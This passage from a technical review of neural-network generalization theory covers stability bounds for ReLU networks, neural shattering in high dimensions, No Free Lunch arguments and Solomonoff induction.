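If the training loss is also no higher than that of the true function, the mean squared distance from the true function is of order $n^{-4/5}$, the best possible rate for functions with bounded total change in slope. Kernel methods, including networks that stay near initialization, can't do better than $n^{-2/3}$ in the worst case. For 10,000 examples, these rates are 0.0006 and 0.002. Qiao and colleagues checked the training-loss condition in experiments but didn't prove that GD meets it.

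Stable minima also can't fit noisy labels exactly in this setting. With $n$ evenly spaced inputs and independent noise of size $\sigma$, a curve through every label has about $n$ bends, each changing the slope by order $\sigma n$. The total slope change is of order $\sigma n^2$, so GD could settle there only with steps of order $1/n^2$. So the theorem avoids the limit that wrong labels place on stability bounds for networks with zero training error, but it also doesn't describe the image classifiers that fitted random labels at ordinary step sizes.

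### Neural shattering in many dimensions

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extended the analysis to inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Flatness again limits a weighted sum of the sizes of the bends, and the gap again goes to zero as $n$ grows. However, the upper bound on the gap is now of order $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, and in the worst case the gap is at least of order $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. For networks with small weights, such as weight decay produces, known bounds give $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension. Ignoring constants, bringing the gap down to 0.1 takes the following number of examples:

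| Input dimension | Stable minima, at least | Stable minima, at most | Small weights, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | $10^{12}$ | 10,000 |
| 10 | 320,000 | $10^{22}$ | 10,000 |
| 20 | 32 billion | $10^{42}$ | 10,000 |

The lower bound relies on the constraint being weak near the edge of the ball. A hidden unit bends the function along a flat surface, and if this surface is at distance $1-h$ from the centre, the unit is active only in the thin cap beyond it. The constraint's weight on such a bend shrinks like $h^{d+2}$, which is $10^{-12}$ for $d=10$ and $h=0.1$. The unit can therefore have very large weights and rise to full height inside its cap with almost no effect on the curvature of the loss.

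A cap of depth $h$ contains a fraction of the ball of order $h^{(d+1)/2}$, so when $h=n^{-2/(d+1)}$, each cap contains about one training example. If separate caps fill the outer shell and the true function can either rise or stay flat in each, one noisy example per cap isn't enough to tell which, so the learner makes errors throughout the shell. In high dimensions, the shell is most of the ball. With 10,000 examples and $d=10$, $h$ is about 0.19, and the shell contains 87% of all inputs.

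Liang and colleagues observed the same pattern in training, with the units' boundaries cutting the training set into small pieces, and named it neural shattering. They trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With a step size of 0.9, the curvature hovered around $2/\eta\approx2.2$, as the theory describes. But each unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples, and the mean squared distance from the true function was 1.1, about the variance of the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the distance was 0.055. Because the step size and weight decay both changed, weight decay may not account for all of the improvement.

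Photographs don't fill a ball evenly, and the weight on each bend depends on where the training inputs lie, so these rates may not apply to them. If they did, no realistic dataset would be large enough, because each photograph has thousands of pixels. Liang and colleagues leave other distributions and deeper networks to future work. The construction also needs bias terms, because without them every unit's boundary passes through the centre of the ball and the unit is active on half of it.

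### Why real data suit these networks

In the random-label experiment, the architecture and the optimizer were the same for both sets of labels, so the difference in test error came from the data. A full explanation of generalization therefore has to include some match between real data and the functions that training tends to produce.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* argues that neither of the usual tools can provide this match. It starts from a No Free Lunch theorem, which can be proved by counting. Suppose there are $N$ possible inputs and $k$ possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of $n$ inputs. Then $k^{N-n}$ functions agree with the data, and at any unseen input, exactly $1/k$ of them output each label. A learner's average accuracy on unseen inputs over these functions is therefore no better than chance.

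In the paper's example, inputs and labels are both numbers from 0 to 18, and a function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The obvious guess, $f(x)=x$, predicts $f(0)=0$. The cubic $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$, with arithmetic modulo 19, fits the same three points but predicts $f(0)=9$. The first function belongs to the class of straight lines and the second to the class $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$. Each class has 361 members, so the union bound gives both the same guarantee. It limits the generalization gap in either class but doesn't show which class contains a good approximation to the truth. Uniform stability has the same limitation, because an algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly stable however badly it predicts.

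One reply is that a learner can allow every function and still avoid overfitting if it has a soft preference for simple ones. The union bound with unequal shares, which gave the bounds for compressed networks, supports this because its limit on the gap between training and test error depends on the length of the function's own description, however flexible the whole class is. With 50,000 examples and a function described in 8,000 bits, the gap is at most 24 percentage points at 95% confidence. On this view, overparameterization is harmless in any kind of model as long as training favours simple functions.

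The paper accepts that a soft preference over all functions ensures that some function fits the data, but objects that this preference prevents overfitting only if it suits the problem. The bound holds for any prior, including one that favours the strange cubic over the straight line. In 2024, Goldblum and colleagues answered No Free Lunch by arguing that real datasets and machine learning models share a low-complexity structure. The paper doesn't dispute this, but raises two questions: which language measures the complexity, and why the next dataset should resemble earlier ones. Past success can't settle the second question, because the counting argument also applies to sequences of learning problems.

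The paper's own answer is to prefer accessible predictors, meaning those that a short program can produce from all the information already available. Solomonoff induction, the ideal version, mixes the predictions of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. If a program has weight $2^{-100}$ in the mixture, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that program's by at most 100 bits, or 0.0001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. Under the main theorem, which sharpens this bound, a predictor can beat the ideal by at most the amount of information its code contains about the data beyond what was already available, up to a constant.

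Defenders of soft preferences can reply that this is itself a soft preference, and that a theory of neural networks may take the simplicity of real data as an empirical fact. The paper responds that its guarantee needs no assumption about the data, because the guarantee is only that no realistic alternative will do much better, not that the predictions will be accurate. However, no computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the evidence that trained networks approximate it is preliminary. Buzaglo and colleagues' result connects random weights to narrow networks, and the paper leaves open whether the same bias extends to all short programs and what it would mean for practical optimizers.
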